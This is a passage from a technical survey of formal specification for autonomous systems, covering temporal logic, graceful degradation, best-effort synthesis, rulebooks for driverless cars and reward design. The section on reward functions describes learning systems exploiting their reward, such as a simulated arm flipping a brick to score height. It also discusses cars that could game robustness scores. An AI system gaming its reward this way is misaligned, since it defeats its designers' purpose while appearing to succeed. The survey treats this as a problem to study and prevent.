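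Shea-Blymyer and Abbas first translated the rule "right-of-way is given, not taken" as an obligation on each car to ensure that either it does not proceed or everybody else gives way. This fails when a car is sliding on a wet road and cannot help proceeding. The car then ought to make everybody else give way, which it has no power to do. The translation also allows every car to wait forever. They replaced it with two obligations, that no car proceed without right-of-way and that the cars as a group give right-of-way to one of them.

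Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's most serious finding is that RSS permits cars to facilitate accidents between other cars. Under RSS, a car is responsible only for avoiding accidents in which it would itself be involved. If it suddenly crosses two lanes and startles a neighbouring driver into hitting somebody else, it is not responsible for that accident under RSS. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas express this as permission not to refrain from facilitating the accident. In Horty's logic, refraining from refraining is equivalent to doing, so this is equivalent to permission to facilitate it.

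The result shows a real gap in the rules, but the proof relies on a strong reading of "facilitate". In this logic, a car sees to an accident only if the accident follows from its action whatever the others do. Most sudden lane changes only make an accident more likely. The translation also treats "not responsible for" as "permitted to", which the people who write a safety standard could dispute.

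The study also includes a model-checking algorithm that shows whether a system has an obligation. It first calculates the best and worst value that each available action could lead to. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas suggest, as an example of a value, the shortest time to collision at any point in a future. The algorithm then finds the optimal actions and uses ordinary temporal model checking to see whether all of them guarantee the required result. Engineers must still build a controller that fulfils the obligation.

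The work consists of definitions, proofs and translated rules, and no car has been driven using them. It assumes that all agents share values, which fits RSS but not roads where some drivers are aggressive. The logic also could not yet express some duties with deadlines, such as changing lanes in the next planning cycle.

### Is the language to blame?

A defender of temporal logic could argue that most of these failures come from poor models of the world and would occur with any formal language. *Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)* (2016) supports this defence. The developers assumed that the forklift's distance sensor would read "clear" after a turn, and they found nothing wrong when they inspected the synthesized controller. In a real room, the forklift turned 90 degrees in a corner, faced another wall, and stopped. The same false assumption would have misled a programmer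 working in any language, just as a false assumption misled the A320's designers, who did not use temporal logic.

Conversely, the developers found some reasonable assumptions too hard to express. When they required the forklift to pick up cargo and not drop it between stations, the specification became unrealizable. In 2026, Tumova and colleagues described the general problem that synthesis methods often assume perfect models of the robot and its surroundings, which real robots don't have.

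The defence holds for the missing proposition, because a deontic rule or a reward function would not cover splashing either if nothing in the model represented it. It also holds for the moving walls, because any method that guarantees success against every permitted environment depends on which environments the designers permit. It holds for sensor faults too, since somebody has to describe them whatever language is used.

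The defence is weaker for the broken assumption. The environment model was wrong in the factory, but the formula made the consequences worse by allowing any behaviour after the first error. A different formula in the same language avoids this, so the fault lies in a common way of using temporal logic. The defence fails for the shortest route, the possibility of reaching D, and obligations after a violation. Even with a perfect model of the warehouse, an LTL formula could not compare two routes, because it applies to one trace at a time.

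### Fit and expressive power

LTL has the same expressive limits for every machine. For example, no LTL formula can state that a thermostat always has the option of switching the heater off, or that it uses as little fuel as possible. Thermostat designers rarely need such statements, because they compare the possible control rules before they install one. After that, they only need to check a few measured values over time, and temporal logic works well for that.

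While driving, an autonomous car has to consider what it knows, what it could still do, and which of several bad options is least bad, so its specification has to deal with these questions too. Temporal logic suits automatic systems better mainly because it fits the questions their designers still have to ask. Its limited expressive power is part of the reason it fits autonomous systems poorly, and epistemic, strategic and deontic logics can supply much of what is missing.

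The rest of the poor fit comes from designers' failure to foresee relevant conditions, not from limited expressive power. A designer can forbid splashing with □¬splash, one of the simplest formulas in LTL, but has to think of splashing first, even when using a richer logic. Temporal logic works well for autonomous systems when the relevant conditions are known, as with the robot that patrols a building and has to stay within wifi range.

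## What should a system do when the assumptions behind its requirements fail?

Meng and Kress-Gazit describe a factory robot that relied on an obstacle staying in one region, but the obstacle moved. A common form of specification then lets the robot do anything, including drive into the obstacle. Researchers have developed three ways to require better behavior. The robot can switch to a weaker requirement it can still meet. Its designers can write the specification in a logic that permits a small failure only if the assumption has also failed. Or the robot can take actions that might still succeed, though none is certain to.

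### Weakening a requirement while the system runs

Chu and Garlan (2024), in *Integrating Graceful Degradation and Recovery through Requirement-driven Adaptation*, work with an unmanned underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline along the seabed and inspects it. In cloudy water the vehicle loses sight of the pipeline and has to move closer. Its designers state this in signal temporal logic:

□[0,1] (visibility < 20 → ◇[0,5] distance to pipeline < 10)

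If visibility is below 20 metres at any point in the next second, the vehicle must come within 10 metres of the pipeline in at most 5 seconds. The designers allow this time limit to change, with 5 seconds as the ideal and 15 seconds as the longest delay they will accept. Similarly, they want thrust to stay above 100 newtons but allow that minimum to drop as low as 50.

While the vehicle is running, its software moves the requirements between these limits:

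1. An event detector watches for events that the designers have named, such as a thruster failure or a drop in visibility.
2. When one occurs, the software uses a model of the vehicle and its surroundings to predict the results of different actions.
3. A solver looks for a new limit and a sequence of actions together. It picks the pair that weakens the requirement least, provided the predicted trace satisfies the weakened version.
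4. When conditions improve, for example because the water clears, the solver looks for the strongest requirement that the vehicle can now meet, up to the ideal.

The solver measures weakening by the change in robustness. Suppose the thrust is 110 newtons now and will be 80 in a second, whatever the vehicle does. With a limit of 100, the robustness is −20. Lowering the limit to 70 raises the robustness to +10, a weakening of 30. But a limit just under 80 would also be met, with a weakening of only about 20, so the solver would choose that.

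Chu and Garlan tested the method in a simulator on 100 randomly generated missions with different failures, visibility and starting positions. They compared it with TOMASys, a framework that picks from actions its designers fixed in advance, such as diving several metres after losing sight of the pipeline. Vehicles that could weaken their requirements inspected 86.10 metres of pipeline on average, compared with 49.63 metres under TOMASys. The distances also varied more, with a standard deviation of 36.68 metres instead of 23.30. Chu and Garlan also added up each vehicle's robustness against the minimum requirements during failures and recoveries. Compared with TOMASys, the total was about twice as high for visibility and 24.3 higher for thrust.

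The inspected distance is more convincing evidence than the robustness result, because the solver optimises a quantity derived from robustness and TOMASys does not. But the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from weakening the requirements, because the vehicle also planned its actions with a predictive model. Chu and Garlan credit both. They read the simulator's source code to check that the model largely matched it. Designers couldn't check a model this way for a real sea, where currents push vehicles off course.

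The search added an average of 0.35 seconds to each control cycle, out of the 0.5 seconds available. In under 2% of cycles the solver found no solution, and the vehicle would then need a simpler fallback. Chu and Garlan consider the method unsuitable for non-negotiable requirements, such as collision avoidance in cars.

### Choosing what may bend

Somebody therefore has to decide which requirements can be relaxed. Jon Whittle and colleagues designed the RELAX language for this in 2010. Whoever writes a requirement marks it as flexible with a phrase such as "as early as possible", and leaves the others strict. RELAX uses fuzzy logic, in which a system can satisfy a requirement to a degree, so a reply after two seconds satisfies "as early as possible" more fully than one after ten. Chu and Garlan require designers to specify a worst acceptable value, but RELAX makes this optional.

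Users can also assign a penalty to each concession. *A\*-based Temporal Logic Path Planning with User Preferences on Relaxed Task Satisfaction* (2025) gives the example of a robot that has to fetch bread and ice cream from a supermarket. If it can't, the user accepts bread from the nearest bakery at a penalty of 5, ice cream from the nearest shop at a penalty of 7, or no ice cream at a penalty of 12. If the supermarket has bread but no ice cream, the robot should therefore try the shop before giving up on ice cream. The user did not list coming home without bread as an option, so the robot may not do that.

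Machines also wear out, and a deadline that a machine met when new may become too tight. Andrew, Dennis and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample-Guided Interval Weakening*, calculate how much longer the deadline must be. Suppose a factory gate must open within 5 seconds of a request, but its motor has slowed. A model checker searches a model of the worn gate and returns a trace in which opening takes 6 seconds. Their algorithm extends the deadline to admit that trace and repeats the check until no counterexamples remain. They proved that the result is the tightest set of time limits the worn system can meet. If the motor can jam altogether, no deadline is long enough, and the algorithm reports this. They tried it on requirements from several real projects.

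Some requirements have no number to adjust. For example, the requirement that an aircraft can land in both high and low winds may hold only for low winds after some damage. *Weakening Goals in Logical Specifications* (Andrew, 2025) describes a way to weaken such requirements automatically, by removing cases until the rest is true again.

### Repairing the assumption

Designers can sometimes keep every guarantee and weaken only the assumption. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel, 2026) illustrates this with an arbiter, which gives two devices turns on a shared connection. The arbiter must eventually grant every request, never grant both devices access at once, and grant nothing while it is locked. Its designers assumed that nobody would ever lock it (written □active), and this assumption failed when somebody did.

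An earlier repair method deletes the assumption. The lock might then last forever, so the arbiter can no longer guarantee that it will both answer requests and respect the lock, and the method deletes the rule about the lock as well. Georgescu and colleagues instead weaken the assumption to □◇active, which means the arbiter always becomes active again sooner or later. The arbiter can wait until then to grant the request, so it still meets all its guarantees. Their algorithm found repairs that kept every original guarantee in all five of their case studies.

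A repaired assumption can still be false. The recorded trace shows that somebody locked the arbiter, but not that anyone will unlock it. If nobody does, the new specification again does not require the arbiter to answer requests. When two repairs both fit the trace, the one that preserves more guarantees may do so by assuming a more favorable environment.

Meng and Kress-Gazit's robot starts this kind of repair during its task. When it detects that the obstacle is out of place, it relaxes the assumption to allow what it observed. If the task is now unrealizable, a program searches for a new skill that would make it realizable, such as driving through a different region. *INPROVF* (2025) uses large language models to help repair robot controllers after the same kind of failure.

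### Excusing small failures only

The methods above change the specification after something has gone wrong. *Robust Linear Temporal Logic* (Tabuada and Neider, 2015) instead changes what the original formula means, so that it already covers the failure. This is meant to let designers keep their LTL formulas without supplying any costs or rankings.

Ordinary LTL makes □p false whether p fails once or all the time. Tabuada and Neider distinguish five cases. Suppose p means that a delivery vehicle has a satellite signal:

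| Signal over an endless run | Strongest formula that is true | Value of □p |
|---|---|---|
| Never lost | □p | 1111 |
| Lost at a finite number of steps | ◇□p | 0111 |
| Lost and regained again and again, forever | □◇p | 0011 |
| Present at a finite number of steps | ◇p | 0001 |
| Never present | none of these | 0000 |

The four digits record whether □p, ◇□p, □◇p and ◇p are true, in that order. Only 1111 counts as true, and the other values are degrees of falsehood, with 0111 the mildest.

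Under the new rule for "if … then", an implication is fully true if the value of the guarantee is at least as high as the value of the assumption, and otherwise it takes the value of the guarantee. Let q mean that the vehicle is inside its lane, and suppose the vehicle satisfies □p → □q under this rule. If it never loses the signal, it never leaves the lane. If it loses the signal for a while and then has it permanently, it may leave the lane but must eventually return and stay there. If the signal keeps coming and going, the vehicle must at least keep returning to the lane. Ordinary LTL would allow the vehicle to drive in the wrong lane forever if it lost the signal even once.

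The same rule gives other familiar formulas graded truth values. A lift that ignores one call violates □(call → ◇open), but if the doors still keep opening when calls keep coming, the formula has the value 0111 instead of being false.

Verification and synthesis remain in the same complexity classes as for ordinary LTL, which *Robust Computation Tree Logic* (2022) lists among the logic's main attractions. The extra truth values do increase the bound on the automaton's size, which contains the factor 5ⁿ instead of 2ⁿ, where n is the number of parts in the formula. For ten parts, the bound is about 9,500 times larger. *Robustness-by-Construction Synthesis* (2022) uses the logic to compute strategies that respond at run time to how badly the environment has violated the assumption.

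But the logic may class a failure as small when people would consider it serious. In Meng and Kress-Gazit's factory, suppose that the obstacle strays into the robot's path, the robot hits it once, and the obstacle then goes back and stays where it belongs. The assumption and the guarantee that the robot and obstacle stay apart have each failed at a finite number of steps, so both have the value 0111. The implication is therefore fully true, and the run with the collision passes, just as it does in ordinary LTL.

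According to *Being correct is not enough* (2021), robust LTL distinguishes only between no violations, finitely many and infinitely many. One collision therefore counts the same as a thousand, as long as the collisions eventually stop. Likewise, it allows the same failures whether a signal is lost for a second or a year. Robust LTL works well for requiring a system to recover after a disturbance, but it doesn't limit the damage before the system recovers.

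### Trying when success is not certain

Suppose a robot has to get through a door that may be jammed. The goal has no useful weaker version, because getting partway through is little help. No strategy is certain to succeed, so the specification is unrealizable and an ordinary synthesis program returns no strategy. Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin (2021), in *Best-Effort Synthesis*, look instead for a strategy that never needlessly gives up the robot's chance of getting through.

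They compare strategies against every behaviour of the environment that the assumptions allow. One strategy strictly dominates another if it succeeds in every case where the other does, and in at least one case where the other fails. A strategy is best-effort if no other strategy strictly dominates it. For the door, the comparison looks like this:

| | The door can open | The door is jammed |
|---|---|---|
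| Push | succeeds | fails |
| Wait | fails | fails |

Pushing never does worse than waiting and sometimes does better, so waiting is not best-effort. The robot therefore pushes, and it does not need to know how likely the door is to be jammed.

A single push is not best-effort either if the door might be stiff and give way on the third attempt, because a robot that keeps pushing succeeds wherever one push would have been enough, and also with the stiff door. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a similar test, in which a person pulled or held a door shut through four attempts by a humanoid robot called Alex, whose hand slipped off the lever each time. The robot opened the door on its fifth attempt, waited for the person to leave the doorway, and was through 65 seconds after the start. Its programmers had foreseen both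 problems and written the retries and the waiting by hand, whereas best-effort synthesis is meant to produce such persistence from the goal and a model of the door.

The definition often leaves several strategies to choose from. If exactly one of two doors is jammed and the robot has time to try only one, each choice succeeds where the other fails. Neither strategy dominates the other, so both are best-effort. To settle the choice, the designers would have to add an assumption, such as that the left door always works.

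Aminof and colleagues build on an earlier proof that a best-effort strategy always exists. If some strategy can guarantee the goal, the best-effort strategies are exactly the ones that guarantee it, so asking for best effort never sacrifices an available guarantee. Their main result is that best-effort synthesis is 2EXPTIME-complete. In the worst case, the time grows doubly exponentially, roughly like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ, where n is the length of the formulas. Ordinary synthesis from LTL is in the same class, which is why the paper's subtitle is "Doing Your Best Is Not Harder Than Giving Up".

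The algorithm translates the goal and the assumption into automata and combines them into one map of possible states. It then solves several games on that map:

1. It finds the states from which the robot can force success as long as the assumption holds, and stores the winning moves.
2. It finds the states from which the environment can still keep to the assumption, and rules out environment moves that would leave them.
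3. For the states where the robot cannot force success, it finds moves that lead to the goal if the environment happens to help.

The robot chooses a move that is certain to work whenever it has one, and otherwise chooses one that might work. If someone frees the door, the robot switches to the plan that is now certain to work.

Aminof and colleagues use a Star Wars example to explain why the assumption must stay separate from the goal. The droid C-3PO has to load boxes and wants to avoid being dismantled before a rescue. His captors will dismantle him if he stops while boxes remain, or if the ship has to leave before he finishes. He cannot guarantee survival, but his best effort is to keep loading. Suppose a designer instead asked for a best effort at the implication "if the captors follow their rules, I survive". Doing nothing on the first step would then also count as a best effort, because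 the implication is true if the captors break their rules and spare him, even though captors who follow their rules would certainly dismantle him.

Best effort alone does not deal with a broken assumption, because the strategy has no further obligations once the environment has violated it. Designers have to remove or weaken the assumption first. Best effort then gives the robot something to do if the goal has become unrealizable. In the factory, a robot with no assumption about the obstacle would wait while its route was blocked, since entering would mean certain failure, and could set off when the route cleared. *Synthesizing Best-effort Strategies under Multiple Environment Specifications* (Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2021) lets designers state several assumptions at once, even contradictory ones, so a designer could describe both an obstacle that stays put and one that wanders.

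### Best effort near people

Robots that share a space with people rarely have a strategy that is guaranteed to succeed, because a person can always interfere. For tasks that end after a finite time, *LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis in Nondeterministic Planning Domains* (2023) reports that computing a best-effort strategy takes only slightly longer than computing a guaranteed one.

*Admissibility Over Winning* (Muvvala and Lahijanian, 2024) argues that best effort is too optimistic for robots. When a robot cannot guarantee success but has not yet failed, almost any move can be part of a best-effort strategy. The robot may wait any finite number of steps before acting, or choose a move that lets a person ruin the task when a safer one is available. The paper therefore has the robot follow a strategy that guarantees success if there is one. Otherwise, the robot prefers moves that cannot make the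 task impossible and that still leave a way to finish it. If there are no such moves, it relies on the person not always doing the worst possible thing.

In Muvvala and Lahijanian's case study, a robot has to dry a box and then arrange it with another one, while a person may move the boxes. One location is out of the robot's reach, so a box that the person puts there is lost for good. The robot starts by trying to grab the box it has to dry before the person does. Once it holds the box, it can keep the task possible by putting the box down where the person cannot move it out of the robot's reach. It then waits for a chance to finish. The combined model of the table and the task had 22,545 states, and computing each type of strategy took between 0.3 and 25 seconds. They admit that the robot's first move can still be too optimistic. For example, their method also allows the robot to start by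 fetching a different box and relying on the person to put the first one where it needs to go.

More recent work covers goals that a robot can partly achieve. *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains* (2025) arranges objectives in tiers of increasing difficulty. The robot guarantees as many tiers as it can, and pursues a harder one if the environment's behaviour makes it achievable. *Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (2026) covers sets of objectives that no strategy can guarantee together, and uses what the robot has observed so far instead of always assuming the worst case. Its prototype added only minor overhead.

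### What designers still have to supply

None of these methods would have enabled the A320's brakes at Warsaw. The computer received the same signal from the uncompressed shock absorber as it does in flight, so it could not detect from that signal that an assumption had failed, and it would not have weakened a requirement. Comparing the signal with the radio altimeter's reading would have exposed the contradiction, but only if someone had thought to program the comparison.

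The system can respond to a failed assumption only if the failure changes a variable already in its model. The underwater vehicle reacts to low visibility and failed thrusters because its designers listed both. It would react to a fishing net caught on its camera only if the net reduced the measured visibility or the thrust. Georgescu and colleagues define a violation as a trace of the environment variables already in the specification. The puddle in the factory yard falls outside this definition because it need not break any written assumption.

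Someone also has to decide what the system may give up. Chu and Garlan's designers do this explicitly when they accept 15 seconds instead of 5. Robust LTL doesn't require designers to specify numbers, but its fixed ranking of failures still determines what may be given up, and it ranks a single collision as the mildest kind of failure. A best-effort strategy doesn't give up any part of the goal, but it may sacrifice anything the goal leaves out. If the goal is only to get through the door, a robot has no reason to stop pushing when the door is stuck because someone has fallen against the other side.

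## How can a specification settle conflicts between goals?

A designer could give the robot at the jammed door a second goal, that nobody gets hurt. The two goals conflict when someone has fallen against the other side, so the designer also has to decide which takes priority. Autonomous systems usually have many goals, and Harel and colleagues doubt that stakeholders can prescribe in advance how to balance them in every case. They write that even for a single situation, it is often almost impossible to state what the system should do. Stakeholders may also disagree. The owner of a chemical plant might want the delivery vehicle to carefully ignore a stop sign when a delivery is very urgent, while the manufacturer has programmed it to always obey the law, to limit its own liability.

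Designers can rank the goals once and have the system apply the ranking to whatever options it has. The alternative is to write an instruction for each possible conflict, but, as with listing situations, designers would have to foresee every case. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) calls this approach cumbersome and often intractable. If designers rank avoiding people above staying in the lane, they don't have to foresee every reason a car might need to leave its lane. A ranking can therefore settle conflicts that nobody foresaw, as long as the designers thought of the goals involved.

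### Rulebooks

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a format for such rankings that the company nuTonomy used for its driverless cars. A rulebook is a set of rules with an order of priority. Each rule is a function that takes a whole course of events, including what other road users do, and returns a violation score. The score is 0 if the car complied fully and rises with the severity of the violation. For example, *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) suggests that a car that strays over the lane divider, by 1 metre at its furthest, could score 1 metre on the rule "stay in lane".

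Designers expect the car to break some rules, so the scores should reflect how serious each violation is. If speeding were scored as pass or fail, slowing down after a brief violation would not improve the car's score. Censi and colleagues recommend scoring the time spent above the limit, perhaps multiplied by the excess speed. For collisions with people, they suggest scoring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that the car brakes even when it is too late to stop. They don't rule out any outcome entirely, because the car must still pick the least terrible option when every option is terrible.

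Two rules in a rulebook can have different priorities or the same priority, or the designers can leave them unranked. The order on rules then gives an order on courses of events. One course x is at least as good as another, y, if

for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there is a higher-priority rule r′ with r′(x) < r′(y).

In other words, wherever x does worse than y, x must do better on something more important. This settles the case of the worker who steps out in front of a delivery vehicle, where hitting the worker had a better combined robustness value than crossing a painted line. If designers rank keeping a distance from people above not crossing the line, the vehicle swerves, no matter how far over the line it goes.

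### A stalled truck beside a solid line

Suppose a driverless car comes up behind a truck that has broken down. On the left is a solid line, which cars may not cross, and an empty oncoming lane. On the right, between the truck and the kerb, is a gap just wide enough for the car, but a cyclist is riding through it. The car plans 60 seconds ahead and has three options, none of which causes a collision. Here are their scores, with invented numbers:

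| Option | Seconds too close to the cyclist | Seconds across the line | Seconds of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait behind the truck | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Cross the line | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| Squeeze past the cyclist | 2 | 0 | 3 |

If designers give the cyclist's space the highest priority, squeezing past is worse than both other options. The choice between waiting and crossing depends on the remaining two rules:

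- If the line ranks above delay, the car waits. A minute later the truck is still there and the scores are the same, so the car keeps waiting for ever.
- If delay ranks above the line, the car crosses. But it would also cross if the truck were about to drive off. If waiting cost 6 seconds and crossing cost 5, the car would cross a solid line to save one second.
- If the designers leave the two rules unranked, neither option is better than the other, and whoever builds the planner has to choose.

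Published examples show similar behaviour. The planner in *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) ranks staying within lane lines above keeping a minimum speed. In one scenario it stopped the car instead of changing lanes, and in another it crossed a dashed line because this was the only way to avoid a collision. *A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) starts from a scenario based on real driving, in which an automated vehicle stays behind a slow cyclist to avoid crossing double solid lines, until a human driver intervenes and overtakes.

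Designers can sometimes remove the conflict by rewriting a rule. Halder and colleagues also use the example of a broken-down vehicle, but their rule is that the car must eventually return to its lane, not that it must never leave. The best of their five example paths passes the vehicle and returns. However, this rule alone wouldn't stop a car from staying on the wrong side longer than necessary.

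### Minimum-violation planning

A rulebook can easily compare three options, but a car has to find a good path among a huge number, and minimum-violation planning is a way to search for one. In *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning* (2013), Reyes Castro, Chaudhari and colleagues developed a version for destinations that a car can reach only by breaking some of its safety rules, and tried it in simulation and on an autonomous urban transport system. *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* (2013) looks for a path that satisfies the most important parts of a temporal logic specification when no path satisfies all of it.

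Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe a method that turns the task into a search for the shortest route:

1. Engineers model the car and its surroundings as a network of states, with a link for each possible move.
2. For each link, the program calculates how much the move violates each rule, usually as the time spent in a forbidden state.
3. It puts these scores in a list in order of priority, with travel time last. Rules with the same priority share one entry, which is their weighted sum.
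4. It adds up the lists along each route and finds the smallest total. It compares the first entries, and looks at later ones only to break ties.

In the truck example, crossing has the list (0, 6, 5) and squeezing past the cyclist has (2, 0, 3). Crossing wins because its first entry is lower. The search has the same computational complexity as ordinary route-finding because each rule must have the form "always P", where P can mention only the present and next steps. This form could express every rule enforced in the 2007 DARPA Urban Challenge, a race for driverless cars.

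This method compares only routes that reach the destination, so it can avoid the endless wait. If the truck never moves in the model, waiting never gets the car to its destination, so the planner crosses the line. But if the model predicts that the truck will leave in an hour, the planner waits, because not crossing the line still ranks above travel time. Requiring arrival also ranks arrival above every rule in the list, so the car would take the gap beside the cyclist if that were the only way through.

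### Thresholds

In a strict order, even a tiny improvement on a high rule outweighs any loss on the rules below it. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, limits this by giving each rule a threshold γ. If ρ is the risk of violating the rule, the new score is

max(ρ − γ, 0)

All options below the threshold count as equally good, so the lower rules decide between them.

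For the truck, designers could put only delay beyond 30 seconds above the line. The first 30 seconds would rank below it and serve as a tiebreaker. The table compares the three orders, all of which rank the cyclist's space first.

| Order below the cyclist's space | Truck about to leave (waiting costs 6 s, crossing 5 s) | Truck stalled for good |
|---|---|---|
| Line, then delay | Waits | Waits for ever |
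| Delay, then line | Crosses to save a second | Crosses |
| Delay beyond 30 s, then line, then remaining delay | Waits | Crosses |

The threshold gives a sensible answer in both cases, but it could fail at a red light, where a queue may also hold the car up for more than 30 seconds. The car would then cross the line to overtake the queue. Designers can add a rule against this if they think of it. The order applies automatically to situations nobody foresaw, but the scores may not distinguish a stalled truck from a queue.

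Designers who set thresholds must also decide how much risk to accept. Wongpiromsarn describes a car travelling at 15 metres per second towards pedestrians on a pavement 25 metres ahead. If the car slows, some of them might think it is giving way. The top rule is to avoid hitting a pedestrian, and a collision is scored by the square of the impact speed.

| Response | Chance that a pedestrian steps out | Score if one does | Effect on lower rules |
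|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going | 0.1% | 225 | None |
| Slow down gently | 1% | 175 | Slows traffic slightly |
| Brake hard to a stop | 2% | 0 | Stops traffic, uncomfortable |
| Keep going, but move over | 0.1% | 0 | Leaves the lane by 1 metre |

Slowing down gently does worse on the top rule than keeping going, with an average score of 1.75 compared with 0.225, because it makes a pedestrian ten times as likely to step out. If the designers accept a 1-in-1,000 chance of a collision, the best response is to keep going. If they accept only a smaller chance, the car should brake hard or move over, depending on whether they tolerate leaving the lane by a metre. Slowing gently can be best if they judge by the worst case and set the threshold between 175 and 225. Wongpiromsarn concludes that no response is best under every choice of threshold and risk measure.

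### Weights

Designers can also give each score a weight and add the results. Suppose the car gets 10 penalty points for each second it is too close to the cyclist, 1 for each second it is across the line and 1 for each second of delay. Crossing then adds up to 11 points, squeezing past to 23 and waiting to 60, so the car crosses. If the truck is about to leave, waiting adds up to only 6 points, so the car waits. These weights handle both cases without a threshold.

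Now suppose the car meets a row of stalled trucks, and passing them would take 40 seconds across the line, with the same delay as before. Crossing adds 45 penalty points, waiting still adds 60, and squeezing past the cyclist still adds 23. The car therefore squeezes past the cyclist, which a strict order with the cyclist's space at the top would never allow. Raising the weight on the cyclist's space to 100 would fix this case, but the designers would have had to foresee it. Halder and colleagues consider weights highly dependent on the scenario and easy to misinterpret. Scores in different units also often need rescaling before adding them makes sense.

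A weighted sum can also miss reasonable compromises. Suppose one path involves 10 seconds of delay and no time across the line, another involves no delay and 10 seconds across the line, and a third involves 6 seconds of each. The path with the lowest weighted sum is chosen. With equal weights, the third path totals 12 and the others 10. Changing the weights always lowers the total for one of the first two paths relative to the third, so no choice of weights selects the third path.

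Weights can reproduce a strict order of priority among rules that a car either breaks or keeps. With four rules, the weights could be 8, 4, 2 and 1, so that breaking the top rule adds a larger penalty than breaking the other three together. This generally fails when scores vary continuously, because a long enough delay can outweigh a short enough time across the line. Halder and colleagues avoid this problem by rounding each score to a limited number of levels and combining the levels into one number, like digits. If the line ranks above delay, crossing might become 061 and waiting 009, so the car waits because 009 is lower. An ordinary solver can then minimise a single number and still follow the strict order, except where rounding hides small differences between scores.

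### Reward functions and how systems exploit them

A reward function replaces the rulebook with a single numerical measure. Designers assign points to states or actions, and the system looks for the behaviour that earns the highest total. The weighted sum for the truck becomes a simple reward function if designers count its penalties as negative points. Many systems learn from a reward function by trial and error, through reinforcement learning. The designers don't have to rank anything, but every priority they care about has to follow from the points.

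The system may find a way to earn points that defeats the purpose of the points. Ivaylo Popov and colleagues at DeepMind reported an example in 2017 from training a simulated robot arm to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. To encourage the arm to lift the red brick, they rewarded it for the height of the brick's underside. The arm learned to flip the brick over instead, which also raised the underside.

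The A320's braking rules also relied on a measurable stand-in for their purpose, but only an unusual landing exposed the flaw. A learning system tries many kinds of behaviour and repeats those that score well, so it can find cases where the measure and the purpose differ, even if those cases would rarely occur by chance.

Ranked rules can have the same weakness, because they also depend on scores. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues warn against using robustness as the score for the top rule. A car could then leave the road to get as far as possible from other vehicles, because the distance would increase its robustness against collisions. Scoring only violations avoids this, since a car that hits nobody already has a perfect score. A strict order also limits the damage from a badly designed low-priority rule. If a correctly scored collision rule ranks above passenger comfort, a car might still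 improve its comfort score in some odd way, but it could not hit someone to do so.

### Treating the stated reward as evidence

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed inverse reward design in 2017 as a way to make systems take a reward function less literally. They assume that designers choose rewards by imagining or testing particular situations. The stated reward is then good evidence of what the designers want in those situations, but weaker evidence about others. The system considers many possible true rewards and calculates how likely each one is:

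P(true reward | stated reward, situations) ∝ P(stated reward | true reward, situations) × P(true reward)

The first factor on the right is high if following the stated reward in those situations would also score well on the possible true reward. The second factor is how plausible that true reward was beforehand.

Suppose the delivery vehicle's designers tested it only in dry yards. They gave 10 points for a delivery, took away 1 point per metre of gravel and did not mention water. The true reward might ignore water, or it might take away 20 points per metre of water. Both possibilities fit the stated reward equally well, because the test yards contained no water. A true reward that favoured gravel would fit badly, because the stated reward made the vehicle avoid gravel.

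The vehicle now meets a puddle and can either drive through a metre of water or take a detour over 3 metres of gravel. The puddle route is worth either 10 or −10 points, and the detour is worth 7 either way. If the vehicle chooses the option with the best worst case, it takes the detour and splashes nobody, even though no designer thought of splashing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this approach on simulated maps where the designer had forgotten about lava. Their robot avoided lava much more often than one that followed the stated reward literally.

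The method works only if the vehicle can tell that water differs from dry ground. It can also make a system too cautious, because anything new might carry a large penalty. Suppose the designers of the car behind the truck tested it only on clear roads, where it never had a reason to cross a solid line. The penalty they stated for crossing would then be weak evidence of the true penalty. If the true penalty might be 100 points a second, the car could lose 605 points in the worst case by crossing but only 60 by waiting, so it would wait.

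### Tests against human judgement

Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026), in *ScenicRules*, tested a rulebook against people's preferences between possible drives. They collected 19 rules, which designers could order in more than 10³⁵ ways, so they sorted the rules into seven groups and ranked whole groups, with safety-critical rules at the top. They compared the results with an existing dataset in which people had judged pairs of paths in 92 traffic scenarios.

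The rulebook picked the path that people preferred in 80.9% of pairs. An earlier rulebook with a decision tree had reached 78.4%, and a random forest, a machine-learning method trained on such judgements, had reached 82.3%. People disagreed with one another, so perfect agreement was unlikely. The median individual matched the group's overall preference about 84% of the time.

Chang and colleagues then searched for the best group order for each scenario, keeping safety-critical rules at the top, and agreement rose to about 86%. In one scenario where pedestrians came close to the car, the standard order ranked swerving to give them more space higher, but most people preferred the car to hold its course because the pedestrians had caused the problem. The scenario-specific orders were fitted to people's judgements, so the gain is better evidence that priorities depend on context than that designers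 could predict them. The details of a rule mattered too. When the rule about the correct side of the road checked only the centre of the car instead of its whole outline, the rulebook's ranking changed for 69 pairs.

Chang and colleagues could not include progress or passenger comfort because of limits in their dataset. The 80.9% figure therefore does not measure how people stuck behind a stalled truck would weigh delay against crossing a solid line.

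*Safety-Oriented Trajectory Ranking from BEV Perception Outputs* (Pohl, Frauendorfer and colleagues, 2026) did include progress. The researchers showed 21 people short overhead videos of seven scenarios, each with two possible paths. Their priority order put safety first, then distance from the target at the end, then path length. It matched 124 of 146 votes (84.9%), compared with 65.1% for a sum that weighted the three criteria equally. Equal weights are a weak baseline, however, because designers would normally tune them.

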